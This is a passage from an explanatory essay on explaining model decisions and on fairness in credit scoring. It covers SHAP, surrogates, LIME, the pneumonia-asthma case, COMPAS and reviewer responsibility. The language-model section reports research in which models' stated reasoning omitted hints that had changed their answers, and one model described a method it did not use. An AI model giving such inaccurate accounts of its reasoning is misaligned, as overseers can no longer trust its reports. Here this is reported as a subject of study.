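The two values add up to −0.40, the whole of the fall. Shapley values always account for the full change in this way. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) consider explanations that assign each input a number and add the numbers up. They show that only Shapley values always sum to the model's output, are zero for absent inputs, and never decrease for an input when the model changes so that the input matters at least as much in every combination. Their method, SHAP, is now one of the most widely used ways to explain models.

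These properties make Shapley values a principled way to divide the fall, but the values don't show what the score would have been if one input had been different. A typical postcode would have raised the applicant's score from 0.30 to 0.60. Someone told that the postcode contributed −0.25 might expect a score of 0.55, which would only just meet the threshold. The difference arises because the applicant's income and postcode together lower the score by 0.10 more than the sum of their separate effects, and the Shapley calculation splits this extra amount equally between them.

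Other models could produce the same explanation but behave differently. For example, a second model could also score 0.70 with both typical values and 0.30 with both of the applicant's, but 0.50 with only a typical postcode and 0.40 with only a typical income. Its Shapley values would again be −0.15 for income and −0.25 for postcode, but neither typical value alone would have led to a loan. An applicant who received only the Shapley values could not tell which model the bank was using.

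Günther and colleagues found a more striking case in a model that predicts heart disease. They plotted the Shapley value of age for one patient and 50 similar ones, and the values appeared to rise with age, suggesting that being older raises the predicted risk. But when they changed only that patient's age, the predicted risk fell as the age went up. The plot was misleading because changing the age also altered the contributions of other inputs. They show that such plots match the model's behaviour exactly only if the model adds up a separate effect for each input.

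The values also depend on the starting point. If the bank had compared the applicant with someone on the same income in a typical postcode, the starting score would have been 0.60, the postcode would have contributed −0.30 and income would have contributed nothing. SHAP normally starts from the average prediction for a sample of people, so whoever picks the sample influences the explanation.

Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because each extra input doubles the number of combinations, and twenty inputs have over a million. Lundberg and Lee therefore estimate the values from a sample of combinations. They also have to replace the inputs left out of a combination, since most models can't handle gaps. A common shortcut draws the replacements from other people's records as if the inputs were unrelated, which can create impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years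 in the same job. The model's scores for these applicants then affect the explanation, and a dishonest developer can use them to manipulate the explanation.

### Building a simpler copy

Someone who can't read a model can build a readable imitation of it, called a surrogate. The bank could run several thousand past applications through the model, record its decisions, and train a short decision tree to predict those decisions rather than who repaid. Each path through the tree gives a rule of the form "if the postcode is in this group and the income is below that level, refuse", so this is one way of extracting rules from a black-box model. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, lists work of this kind going back to 1995.

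The bank then checks how often the tree and the model agree, which is called fidelity. The rule "refuse applicants from this postcode and approve the rest" matches the model's decisions on all four applications in the loan case, but it leaves out income, which changed the score by up to 0.20. A rule can therefore match every decision tested and still leave out an input that affects the score.

Comparing scores rather than decisions exposes some of this. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) defines disagreement as the average squared difference between the surrogate's output and the model's:

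*D* = average of (*g*(*x*) − *f*(*x*))²

Here *g* is the surrogate and *f* the model. Suppose the one-rule tree gives each application the average score for its postcode, which is 0.65 for the typical postcode and 0.40 for the applicant's. It is off by 0.05 on the two applications from the typical postcode and by 0.10 on the two from the applicant's, so *D* is 0.00625. But if the bank tested the tree mainly on people from typical postcodes, *D* would be close to 0.0025 and the tree would look better than it is for people like the applicant. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* emphasises that a fidelity figure applies only to the mix of cases used to calculate it.

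A decision tree built to imitate a model can match most of its decisions but miss many of its refusals. Suppose the model approves 9,000 of 10,000 applications and the tree agrees with it on 9,500. The tree's fidelity is 95%, only five percentage points higher than if it approved everybody. If 450 of the 500 disagreements are people whom the model refused and the tree approved, the tree reproduces only 55% of the 1,000 refusals, which are the decisions people most want explained. For this reason, some researchers calculate fidelity separately for each type of decision, according to *Unifying VXAI*.

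The cases on which the tree and the model disagree may also have something in common. If few applicants have repaid a loan early, a short tree can ignore early repayment and still match the model in most cases. The people the faulty data harmed might then make up many of the disagreements, so the bank should check who is affected before dismissing the disagreements as noise. This check would still miss the refused applicant, because the tree also refuses that applicant, but without using early repayment.

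Some surrogates approximate the model only near one case. The best-known method, LIME, creates variations on an application, runs them through the model and fits a simple formula to the results, giving the closest variations the most weight. Near the refused application, the formula might add 0.20 for a typical income and 0.30 for a typical postcode. These amounts are exactly right for either change alone, but for both together the formula would predict 0.80, whereas the model gives 0.70. Because LIME picks variations at random, running it twice can produce different explanations. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses small trees in place of the simple formula and measures both the stability and the fidelity of the explanations.

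Even a surrogate that closely copies a black-box model may miss what makes the model more accurate than a simple one. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, tested linear surrogates of neural networks on a range of prediction tasks. Some matched the networks' outputs closely but performed no better at the task than simple models. In several cases they did worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. If the network's extra accuracy comes from the small part of its behaviour that the surrogate doesn't copy, the surrogate explains only the performance that the bank could have got from a scorecard.

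### Patterns over many cases

A partial dependence plot, which the statistician Jerome Friedman described in 2001, shows how a model's average prediction changes with one input. To make one for income, the bank would take a sample of applications, set everyone's income to £20,000, leave the rest of each application unchanged and average the model's scores. It would repeat this for £25,000, £30,000 and so on, and draw a line through the averages. The bank only needs to be able to run the model to do this.

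The averaging can hide large differences between people. In the loan case, a typical income adds 0.10 to the score in a typical postcode and 0.20 in the applicant's. If applicants differed only in these two inputs and nine in ten lived in typical postcodes, the plot would show a gain of 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.11, just over half the applicant's gain. If an input raised half the applicants' scores and lowered the other half's by the same amount, the line would be flat. Drawing a separate line for each applicant reveals such differences. Like SHAP, the method can also create unrealistic applicants, because it assigns every income it tests, including a surgeon's, to every student in the sample.

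A pattern can also be real and still be dangerous to act on. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example. In the mid-1990s, a large project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate method, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression.

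The project also tried a less accurate method that produced readable rules. One rule linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was present in the data, but only because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where effective treatment reduced their risk below that of other patients. A hospital that followed the rule might have sent them home without that care.

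The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, but chose not to use the networks on patients because they didn't know what else might need correcting. For example, if pregnant women had also received more intensive treatment, a network could have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The project used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could see the weight it gave to asthma and change it.

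Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients. They used an interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each input, along with a few terms for pairs of inputs. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than a random forest's 0.846, so the readable model was no less accurate in this case. The asthma pattern appeared again. The model also predicted lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care.

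Nobody noticed these other patterns in the 1990s. The rule-based method did not produce rules about chest pain or heart disease, though the neural network had probably learned the patterns, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. A readable surrogate can likewise reveal one problem in a black-box model and miss others like it.

The curves also reflected how staff had kept the records. For 91% of patients, the heart rate was recorded as zero because staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. An analyst who didn't know this would misread the curve, much as the developer in the loan case misread "closed".

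A partial dependence plot of the neural network could have shown that asthma lowered the predicted risk, but not why. Explaining the pattern required knowing how hospitals treated asthma patients. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests adding the treatment as an input, after which a retrained model would probably show that asthma by itself raises the risk. But that requires a record of the treatment, and hospitals wanted the prediction before deciding how to treat the patient.

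### Language models

Suppose the bank also uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to read the letter that came with the application and recommend approval or refusal. The methods above are designed for models that take a fixed list of inputs and output one number, but a language model reads and writes free text and may answer the same request differently each time.

Researchers can now read some of what happens inside such models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the AI company Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku produced certain answers. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model internally represented "Texas" before it answered "Austin". The researchers confirmed this by replacing the internal pattern for Texas with the one for California, which changed the answer to "Sacramento". But the method gave them satisfying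 insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of what the model was doing.

Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* that such work also requires deep expertise and is hard to transfer between types of model. It also requires access to the model's parameters, which a bank that rents a model over the internet doesn't have. The bank might instead study a freely available model that gives similar answers. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that this can mislead, because two models can make the same predictions, or even work in similar ways internally, without relying on the same parts of the input.

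Goethals and colleagues' method needs only the ability to run the model. They run a prompt many times and use a separate program, a classifier, to score each output for some characteristic, such as negative sentiment. If the combined score is above a chosen threshold, they replace one word of the prompt at a time with underscores and run each new version. Any word whose removal brings the score below the threshold is a "prompt-counterfactual explanation". If single words aren't enough, they try combinations.

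In one example, researchers asked GPT-2, an early language model, 100 times for a "horrible" short story about a dog. The stories were negative on average. Without the word "horrible", the average was positive, though many stories were still negative. The word therefore explains the negative average. A user who wanted almost no negative stories would need a different threshold and might get a different explanation, or none.

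For the loan, the bank could run the letter through the model ten times and count the recommendations to refuse. If there were eight, and only three after the bank masked the name of the applicant's street, the street name would be an explanation. With so few runs, a smaller difference might be due to chance. At ten runs per test, a 20-word prompt needs 200 runs to test each word and another 1,900 to test every pair, and a real letter is much longer. Goethals and colleagues suggest masking whole sentences in longer texts, but the bank would then know only which sentence mattered.

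The language model's own explanation would be much easier to get, but it is just more generated text, and nothing ensures that it matches the computation behind the recommendation. The Anthropic team saw this when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Internally, one path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the model was asked how it got the answer, its reply described the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the one.

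The written reasoning that many newer models produce before answering has a similar weakness. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), another Anthropic team added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models date from early 2025, and other models' rates could differ.

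The bank can at least test a stated reason. If the language model's stated reason for recommending refusal is unstable employment, staff can edit the letter to show ten years in one job and run the model on it several times. If the model still recommends refusal just as often, employment alone did not determine the recommendation. If it now recommends approval, employment did matter, but the street name or anything else in the letter that the model's answer left out may have mattered too.

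## What can those patterns show about fairness?

When the bank tested altered versions of the refused application, replacing the postcode with a typical one raised the score from 0.30 to 0.60, enough for a loan. Before concluding that the model is unfair, the bank also needs to know whether the postcode is a proxy for ethnicity, whether it predicts repayment in its own right, and whether a less harmful input would predict repayment as well.

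A proxy is an input that carries information about a protected characteristic, a trait such as race or sex on which the law forbids discrimination. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank whose model learns that people from one postcode often defaulted. The training data contain nothing about skin colour, but if the postcode correlates with racial origin, refusing loans to its residents harms people of that origin.

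A proxy can look like a good predictor of repayment even if it has no independent connection with it. Suppose that people in ethnic group A default on 50% of their loans and people in group B on 20%, wherever they live. In a postcode where 80% of borrowers belong to group A, 44% of loans default (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 20%). Where only 20% belong to group A, the figure is 26%. A model trained on these loans will give lower scores to applicants from the first postcode, even though living there doesn't make anyone less likely to repay.

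The bank can test whether the postcode predicts default only by standing in for ethnicity by comparing default rates among borrowers of the same ethnicity in different postcodes. In this example the rates would be the same, so the postcode adds nothing beyond ethnicity. If they differed, perhaps because a large local employer had closed, the postcode would carry some information of its own.

Even then, another input might predict as well with less harm. The developer could replace the postcode with applicants' records of paying rent, retrain the model, and compare its accuracy and refusals in each group with the old model's. If the new model were just as accurate and refused fewer reliable people in group A, the bank would struggle to justify keeping the old one. All of these checks require data on applicants' ethnicity, which the bank did not need when it tested the postcode.

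### Why deleting the characteristic is not enough

Leaving ethnicity out of the training data may not prevent discrimination. The model in the example was not given ethnicity, but it still learned to mark down the postcode where most borrowers belonged to group A. The researchers Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst call this "redundant encodings", because other data also reveal who belongs to a protected group. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), a paper from the lending company Upstart, lists postcodes, surnames and occupations among the inputs that can reveal this.

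Deleting the proxies as well reduces accuracy, since many of them also help predict repayment. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves how much can be lost. Suppose two groups have different default rates, and the inputs reveal nothing about which group people belong to, either overall or separately among defaulters and among reliable borrowers. Then the inputs also reveal nothing about who will default. Defaulters look the same in both groups, and so do reliable borrowers, but one group has a larger share of defaulters. The groups can therefore look alike overall only if defaulters and reliable borrowers look alike too.

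Removing only some of the information preserves some accuracy. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* proposes such a method, which identifies the inputs that act as significant proxies and then adjusts them. Deleting ethnicity from the bank's records altogether would be a mistake, though, because nobody could then compare the model's effects on the two groups.

### Unequal treatment and unequal effect

Disparate impact, the basis of Mobley's claim against Workday, means that a neutral rule has unequal effects. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. The rough European equivalents are indirect and direct discrimination, respectively.

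Patterns in a model's predictions cannot show whether its developer intended to discriminate, because deliberate and accidental discrimination by proxy could produce identical scores. According to *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025), a company that wants to reject people of a certain ethnicity can hide this by rejecting people from certain postcodes, a practice known as "masking". Accidental discrimination by proxy is probably more common, and European law would usually class it as indirect discrimination.

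A pattern can be enough to show unequal treatment if the model directly uses a characteristic such as sex or mother tongue. In July 2015 the company Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a Finnish-speaking man in his thirties, from a sparsely populated area, who was trying to buy building materials online. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, he had no record of missed payments, and the company did not look into his income. An outside scoring service had scored him on his place of residence, sex, age and mother tongue. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman or had spoken Swedish.

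In 2018 Finland's discrimination tribunal ordered the company to stop using this method, under threat of a €100,000 fine. Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring* reports that the tribunal classed the practice as direct discrimination on several grounds at once. The same kind of test would not work on the bank's model, because ethnicity is not one of its inputs and so cannot be changed from one value to another.

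The Finnish company could not avoid responsibility by buying the score from another company. FIN-FSA, Finland's financial supervisor, holds banks responsible for ensuring that their lending decisions are lawful, even when an outside agency assesses the customers. Eight years after the ruling, FIN-FSA's *Thematic review on the assessment of consumers' creditworthiness* (2026) found that some lenders had still not checked whether the criteria in their scoring models complied with equality law.

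In the United States, the dispute is over whether lenders can be liable for the unequal effects of their practices, known as disparate impact. Federal credit rules included an "effects test", first published in 1977 according to the consumer group NCLC. Under this test, a lender could be liable for disparate impact unless the practice met a legitimate business need that a less harmful practice could not meet as well. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test in April 2026, and its *12 CFR Part 1002* now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. Greenberg Traurig notes in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that courts may disagree. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, announced a legal challenge by the National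 Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers.

New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports that lenders argue the rule pushes them towards race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids. The argument has some force, because the simplest way to narrow a gap between groups is to consider which group each person belongs to. But a lender could also narrow the gap by replacing the postcode with rent records, without considering anyone's race.

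### Three ways to compare groups

Researchers measuring unequal effects mostly compare groups in one of three ways. Below, Y is 1 for someone who would default and 0 for someone who would repay. F is 1 if the model flags the person for refusal and 0 otherwise, S is the score, and A and B are the groups. P(F = 1 | Y = 0, A) is the share flagged among members of group A who would repay.

- Equal approval rates: the model approves the same share of each group, so P(F = 0 | A) = P(F = 0 | B).
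- Equal error rates: the model wrongly flags the same share of reliable people in each group, so P(F = 1 | Y = 0, A) = P(F = 1 | Y = 0, B), and misses the same share of defaulters, so P(F = 0 | Y = 1, A) = P(F = 0 | Y = 1, B).
- Equal meaning of a score: people with the same score are equally likely to default whichever group they belong to, so P(Y = 1 | S = s, A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, B) for every score s.

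For a yes-or-no decision, a simpler version of equal meaning compares only the people the model flags: P(Y = 1 | F = 1, A) = P(Y = 1 | F = 1, B).

This example has 100 applicants from each group, with the same default rates as before, and assumes for now that the bank could find out who would have repaid. The model flags 80% of the defaulters in each group, and 80% of the people it flags would default.

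| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 50 | 20 |
| Defaulters flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Reliable borrowers flagged | 10 | 4 |
| Approval rate | 50% | 80% |
| Share of defaulters missed | 20% | 20% |
| Share of reliable borrowers wrongly flagged | 20% | 5% |
| Share of flagged people who would default | 80% | 80% |
| Share of approved people who would default | 20% | 5% |

Flagged borrowers are equally likely to default in both groups, and the model catches the same share of defaulters in each. Yet it wrongly refuses 10 of the 50 reliable borrowers in group A and only 4 of the 80 in group B, so a reliable member of group A is four times as likely to be refused. Approved members of group A also default four times as often as approved members of group B.

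### Why the measures conflict

The gap in wrong refusals follows from the default rates. If 80% of flags are right, the model makes one wrong flag for every four right ones. Group A has more defaulters to catch, so it gets more right flags and therefore more wrong ones, and these fall on a smaller number of reliable people. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula:

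share of reliable people wrongly flagged = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *c*

Here *p* is the group's default rate, *v* is the share of flagged people who would default, and *c* is the share of defaulters whom the model flags. The formula gives a wrong-refusal rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B. If *v* and *c* are the same in both groups but *p* is not, the two rates can be equal only if the model wrongly refuses no one or flags no defaulters.

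The bank could give up one of the other equalities. If it cut wrong refusals in group A to 5% while keeping *v* at 80%, the model could catch only 20% of that group's defaulters. Alternatively, the bank could refuse 12 more reliable borrowers from group B. The rate of wrong refusals would then be 20% in both groups, but nobody in group A would be better off, and only half of the flagged people in group B would be likely defaulters.

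Moving the threshold does not close the gap in error rates between groups if the threshold is the same for everyone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) simulates 20,000 people in two groups with base rates (the share of a group with the outcome in question) of 50% and 30%. The gap remained at every threshold. A separate threshold for each group could close it, but setting different thresholds for ethnic groups is unequal treatment.

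Equal approval rates can conflict with accuracy. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) points out that even a model that never made a mistake would fail the equal-approval test if base rates differed. In the example, such a model would approve 50 people from group A and 80 from group B. To approve 65 from each, the bank would have to lend to 15 people in group A who would default and refuse 15 in group B who would repay.

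Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores. Suppose that each person's score is a probability of default and means the same in both groups. The average score in each group must then equal its default rate, which is 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B. Suppose also that defaulters have the same average score *x* in both groups, and reliable borrowers the same average *y*. It follows that

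0.5*x* + 0.5*y* = 0.5 and 0.2*x* + 0.8*y* = 0.2

The only solution is *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, which means the model predicts every outcome with certainty. So a score can meet all these conditions only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. This is true whether an algorithm or a person assigns the score.

Better prediction reduces the conflict between fairness measures. In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) study scores that are correct on average across the whole population. They add up the differences between groups in what a given score means and in the average scores of people with the same outcome, giving most weight to cases where the groups overlap. The total equals the model's mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how unevenly the groups are spread between the two outcomes. Halving the error therefore halves the total, while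 a correction that leaves the error unchanged only moves unfairness from one measure to another. However, differences in opposite directions cancel out, so individual differences can be large even when the total is small.

### The COMPAS dispute

These results grew out of an argument about COMPAS, a program that scores defendants in American courts from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and checked whether the police arrested the same people again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts any score of 5 or more as higher risk.

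| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, arrested again | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, not arrested again | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, arrested again | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, not arrested again | 990 | 1,139 |

ProPublica concentrated on COMPAS's errors. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 45% of black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% of white defendants (349 of 1,488). Among those with a new arrest, it had failed to flag 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants. COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, replied that flagged defendants in both groups were about as likely to be arrested again. ProPublica's own counts support this, since 63% of flagged black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants had a new arrest.

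Both sides could be right because they divided the same numbers by different totals. COMPAS wrongly flagged 805 black defendants, who were 45% of the black defendants with no new arrest but 37% of the black defendants it flagged. It wrongly flagged 349 white defendants, and the corresponding figures were 23% and 41%. Because 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants had a new arrest, Chouldechova's formula implies that a flag equally predictive of a new arrest for both groups must have unequal error rates.

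Chouldechova also found a considerable gap at a cut-off of 7, higher than the one ProPublica used to flag defendants, which critics had called too low. Differences in criminal history did not explain all of the gap. Among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones, and 1.72 times after adjusting for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge.

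ProPublica's data also included too many reoffenders, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). This mistake affects the figures for how often flagged defendants reoffended, but it hardly changes the error rates on which ProPublica had based its accusation.

### What outcome tests can and cannot establish

Nobody in this dispute needed to know how COMPAS worked. Anyone with a model's decisions, the later outcomes and people's group membership can measure how often the model refuses people and how often it errs for each group, and can check whether its scores mean the same thing across groups. A developer cannot dismiss such findings by saying outsiders don't understand its model.

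But these findings are about groups, and the refused applicant might learn nothing from them. If early repayment is equally common in both ethnic groups, the fault introduced by the code "closed" lowers scores in both, and comparing the groups may not reveal it.

Lenders also lack outcomes for the people they refuse. The bank can see that 20% of the people it approves from group A default, but it never learns that 10 of the people it refused would have repaid. To estimate how many reliable borrowers it turns away, it would have to lend to a random sample of the people the model flags, or find records from before it used the model.

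The bank's records also leave out people who never applied. A bank whose advertising put off most of group A could still show excellent figures for the few who applied. American rules forbid lenders to discourage applicants on prohibited grounds, but in April 2026 the CFPB narrowed this protection to statements that show an intent to discriminate.

Recorded outcomes may be biased. According to *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026), if the "correct" labels came from discriminatory judgements, a better result on a fairness measure does not show that anyone has received justice. The COMPAS data record arrests rather than crimes, and Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often, a score can predict arrests equally well for both groups and still misjudge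 who commits crimes. Loan defaults are easier to record accurately, but a lender that gave some customers more time to catch up before recording a default would create the same problem.

A group's average can also hide differences within the group. Suppose group A's 50 reliable borrowers are 25 men and 25 women, and all 10 people wrongly refused are women. The error rate is then 40% for women and zero for men, though the rate for the whole group is still 20%. Testers can divide people further, such as by age or disability, but each division leaves fewer people to count. In a subgroup with five reliable borrowers, one wrong refusal, which could easily be chance, changes the rate by 20 percentage points.

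Adding more tests does not completely solve the problem. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if the data for two groups differ at all, a model that passes every fairness test on a finite list will still fail some other test. A bank therefore cannot certify a model as fair by working through a fixed list. However, the theorem doesn't show that every model is unfair, because it counts every statistical difference between the groups as a possible violation, including differences nobody would object to.

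### Questions that patterns cannot answer

To choose between the measures, someone has to decide which mistakes matter most, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that this depends on the decision being made. If a medical screening test only leads to a second look, missed cases may matter most. When a court decides whether to detain people, the worst error is to hold someone who would not have offended. A doctor who applies one threshold to every patient needs a score that means the same for all of them. Lending has no obvious answer, because a wrong refusal harms the applicant, while a loan that someone cannot repay harms both the borrower and the bank.

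Research on public opinion offers limited help. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people, most of them with some technical background, about an imaginary model that detects cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B". In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate, and one trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants rated the fairness of three combined models. The first was 88% accurate for both races, the second was 83% accurate for both, and the third was 88% accurate for one race and 78% for the other.

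People preferred equal accuracy when the separate models performed equally well, or when participants did not know how well the models performed. When the separate models differed, people on average gave their highest ratings to the combined model that kept the difference. This is odd, because 88% for both would have been better for Race B and no worse for Race A. Tong and colleagues suggest that people used the original figures as a reference point. The preference for keeping the difference was weaker, and no longer statistically significant, when the race with the better results also had more training data, so participants seem to have cared about why the groups differed.

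The survey used accuracy as a proxy for differences in base rates, which are harder to explain, so it tests opinions about base rates only indirectly. Its participants also judged an invented case in which they had nothing at stake, and people whom a bank had refused might answer differently.

Base rates can change too. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) treats them as partly a result of how people respond to the incentives that a classification system creates. If reliable members of group A expect to be refused anyway, they have less reason to build a good credit record. A bank that treats today's default rates as fixed may therefore help to preserve them.

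The Finnish case raises the question of whether lenders should base such decisions on predictions about groups. The tribunal said nobody could deduce a person's ability to repay from where they live, even with statistical methods. This is doubtful as a claim about statistics, since a postcode can predict default across thousands of loans. It is more convincing as an objection to refusing someone with no record of missed payments because of how their neighbours behaved. The tribunal did not forbid scoring, but it required lenders to consider a person's own credit history and not to decide on group statistics alone. By that standard, the bank could count the applicant's early repayment if it interpreted that record correctly, but could not refuse the loan because of the postcode alone.

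## Can explanations let a reviewer catch unfairness and answer for the decision?

The loan officer was the last person who could have stopped the refusal, but saw only the score of 0.30 on the screen. The bank could add a post-hoc explanation, such as a list of the inputs that lowered the score most. Officers might then overrule more of the unfair scores. The applicant would also have a stronger complaint against an officer who read the explanation and confirmed the refusal anyway.

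### The argument for giving reviewers reasons

*From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical human resources manager, Herbert, who uses a model to help choose among job applicants. Herbert follows the model's recommendation to reject April, not knowing that it marked her down because she is a Black woman. He had good reason to think the model was free of such bias, because a trustworthy organisation had accredited it.

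Herbert knows that he is rejecting April, but not that he is discriminating against her, although both describe the same act. Baum and colleagues hold that people are directly responsible for an act only under descriptions they were in a position to know. Herbert is therefore responsible for the rejection but not for the discrimination. Because of the accreditation, he isn't to blame for his ignorance either.

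If an explanation showed Herbert that April's race and sex had lowered her ranking, he would know that following the recommendation meant discriminating. Eva Schmidt, a co-author of the paper, writes in the Lamarr Institute's *That wasn't me!* that recruiters would then understand the "moral significance" of their decision. If Herbert still rejected April, she could rightly blame him.

The model might instead have used proxies, such as April's university, hobbies and postcode. An explanation that listed them would give Herbert grounds to suspect discrimination, though not proof of it. He might recognise the university as a historically Black one and check how the model had ranked similar candidates from other universities.

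Baum and colleagues also consider what happens when the reviewer's ranking differs from the model's. Suppose Herbert reads the applications himself and puts April in his top three, but the model does not. The model may be biased, or its ranking may reflect a tendency of people with April's combination of qualifications to leave soon for better jobs. Without an explanation, Herbert cannot tell which, so his choice between the two rankings is arbitrary. If the rankings match, he would have made the same decision without the model. Baum and colleagues conclude that an unexplained recommendation is either pointless or leaves the reviewer without the knowledge that responsibility requires.

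That conclusion is too strong, because a reviewer can sensibly defer to a model that has usually been right before. Baum and colleagues accept this, but reply that success in picking the best applicant is hard to measure. A bank has better records, since it sees which of its borrowers default. But even with a good record, the loan officer could not tell whether this refusal was a mistake or depended on the applicant's ethnicity. The argument about hidden discrimination therefore applies to lending, even if the argument about disagreement is weaker there.

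Baum and colleagues want a reviewer to be responsible partly because the developer and the company may have a good excuse, like the careful developer in the loan case. But a self-driving car may have no time to explain an emergency to a human and hand over control, and they accept that leaving a responsibility gap may sometimes be better in such cases.

### What the argument assumes

The explanation has to report what the model relied on. Since nobody can read a black-box model's rules, Baum and colleagues suggest approximating them with a simpler model that behaves similarly in cases like the one at hand, as LIME does. Whether Herbert is responsible then depends on how good the approximation is, because if it leaves out April's race, he still doesn't know that the model used it.

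An explanation also has to be selective, because too much information can distract the reader. Baum and colleagues would show only the most important reasons and provide others on request. They would also show how each reason counted, which a counterfactual explanation may not do. Suppose April got into Yale after her mother bribed the university, and Herbert learns that the model would have recommended her without the bribe. The model may have treated the bribe as evidence against April's character, or merely stopped counting the Yale degree in her favour. Herbert might agree with one of these judgements and reject the other.

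Reviewers also need some background knowledge. A manager who does not know that models can discriminate through proxies might see nothing odd in a list of universities and postcodes. Baum and colleagues say that whoever failed to prepare the manager for the job may then be responsible instead.

In the loan case, the Shapley values calculated earlier were −0.15 for income and −0.25 for postcode. An officer who saw them would have reason to ask why the postcode mattered so much, but would learn nothing about the early repayment, because the bank's test had left that input unchanged. If the explanation had listed "repaid a loan early" among the reasons for the low score, the officer could have seen that something was wrong without statistical training.

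### Can people spot the unfairness?

In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested explanations that were accurate but left out what the model relied on. Using data on 20,000 people who had taken the American bar exam, they built a model that predicts every Black man will fail and everyone else will pass. It is right 93.7% of the time, but predicting that everyone will pass would be right 94.8% of the time.

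The 83 participants each reviewed eight candidates and judged whether each would pass the exam. Everyone saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model. One group also saw statistics on the model's accuracy. Another saw those statistics, charts of the candidate's characteristics, and profiles of three similar candidates with their real exam results. Showing real results instead of the model's predictions helped to hide that it predicted every Black man would fail. All the information was correct, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and sex.

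Participants who received the most material followed the model in 82.6% of cases, compared with 69.5% in the other conditions. When the model was wrong, they followed it 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3%. They also reported more trust in it than the group that received the least material. Of the 28 people in that group, 12 mentioned problems with race or sex, a higher share than in either other group. No participant fully worked out what the model used.

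Each group had fewer than 30 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The experiment doesn't refute Baum and colleagues, because no participant saw the model's actual reasons. But it suggests a bank could make its officers worse at catching discrimination by giving them more true information.

People did better when the screen showed the unfairness directly. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a dashboard for a model that suggests vacancies to job seekers. It scored each group of candidates on four fairness measures and overall, with colours to mark bad results. The candidates were fictional, and the researchers had built in biases by age, gender and language fluency. They asked 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers to choose a characteristic and name the group the model treated worst.

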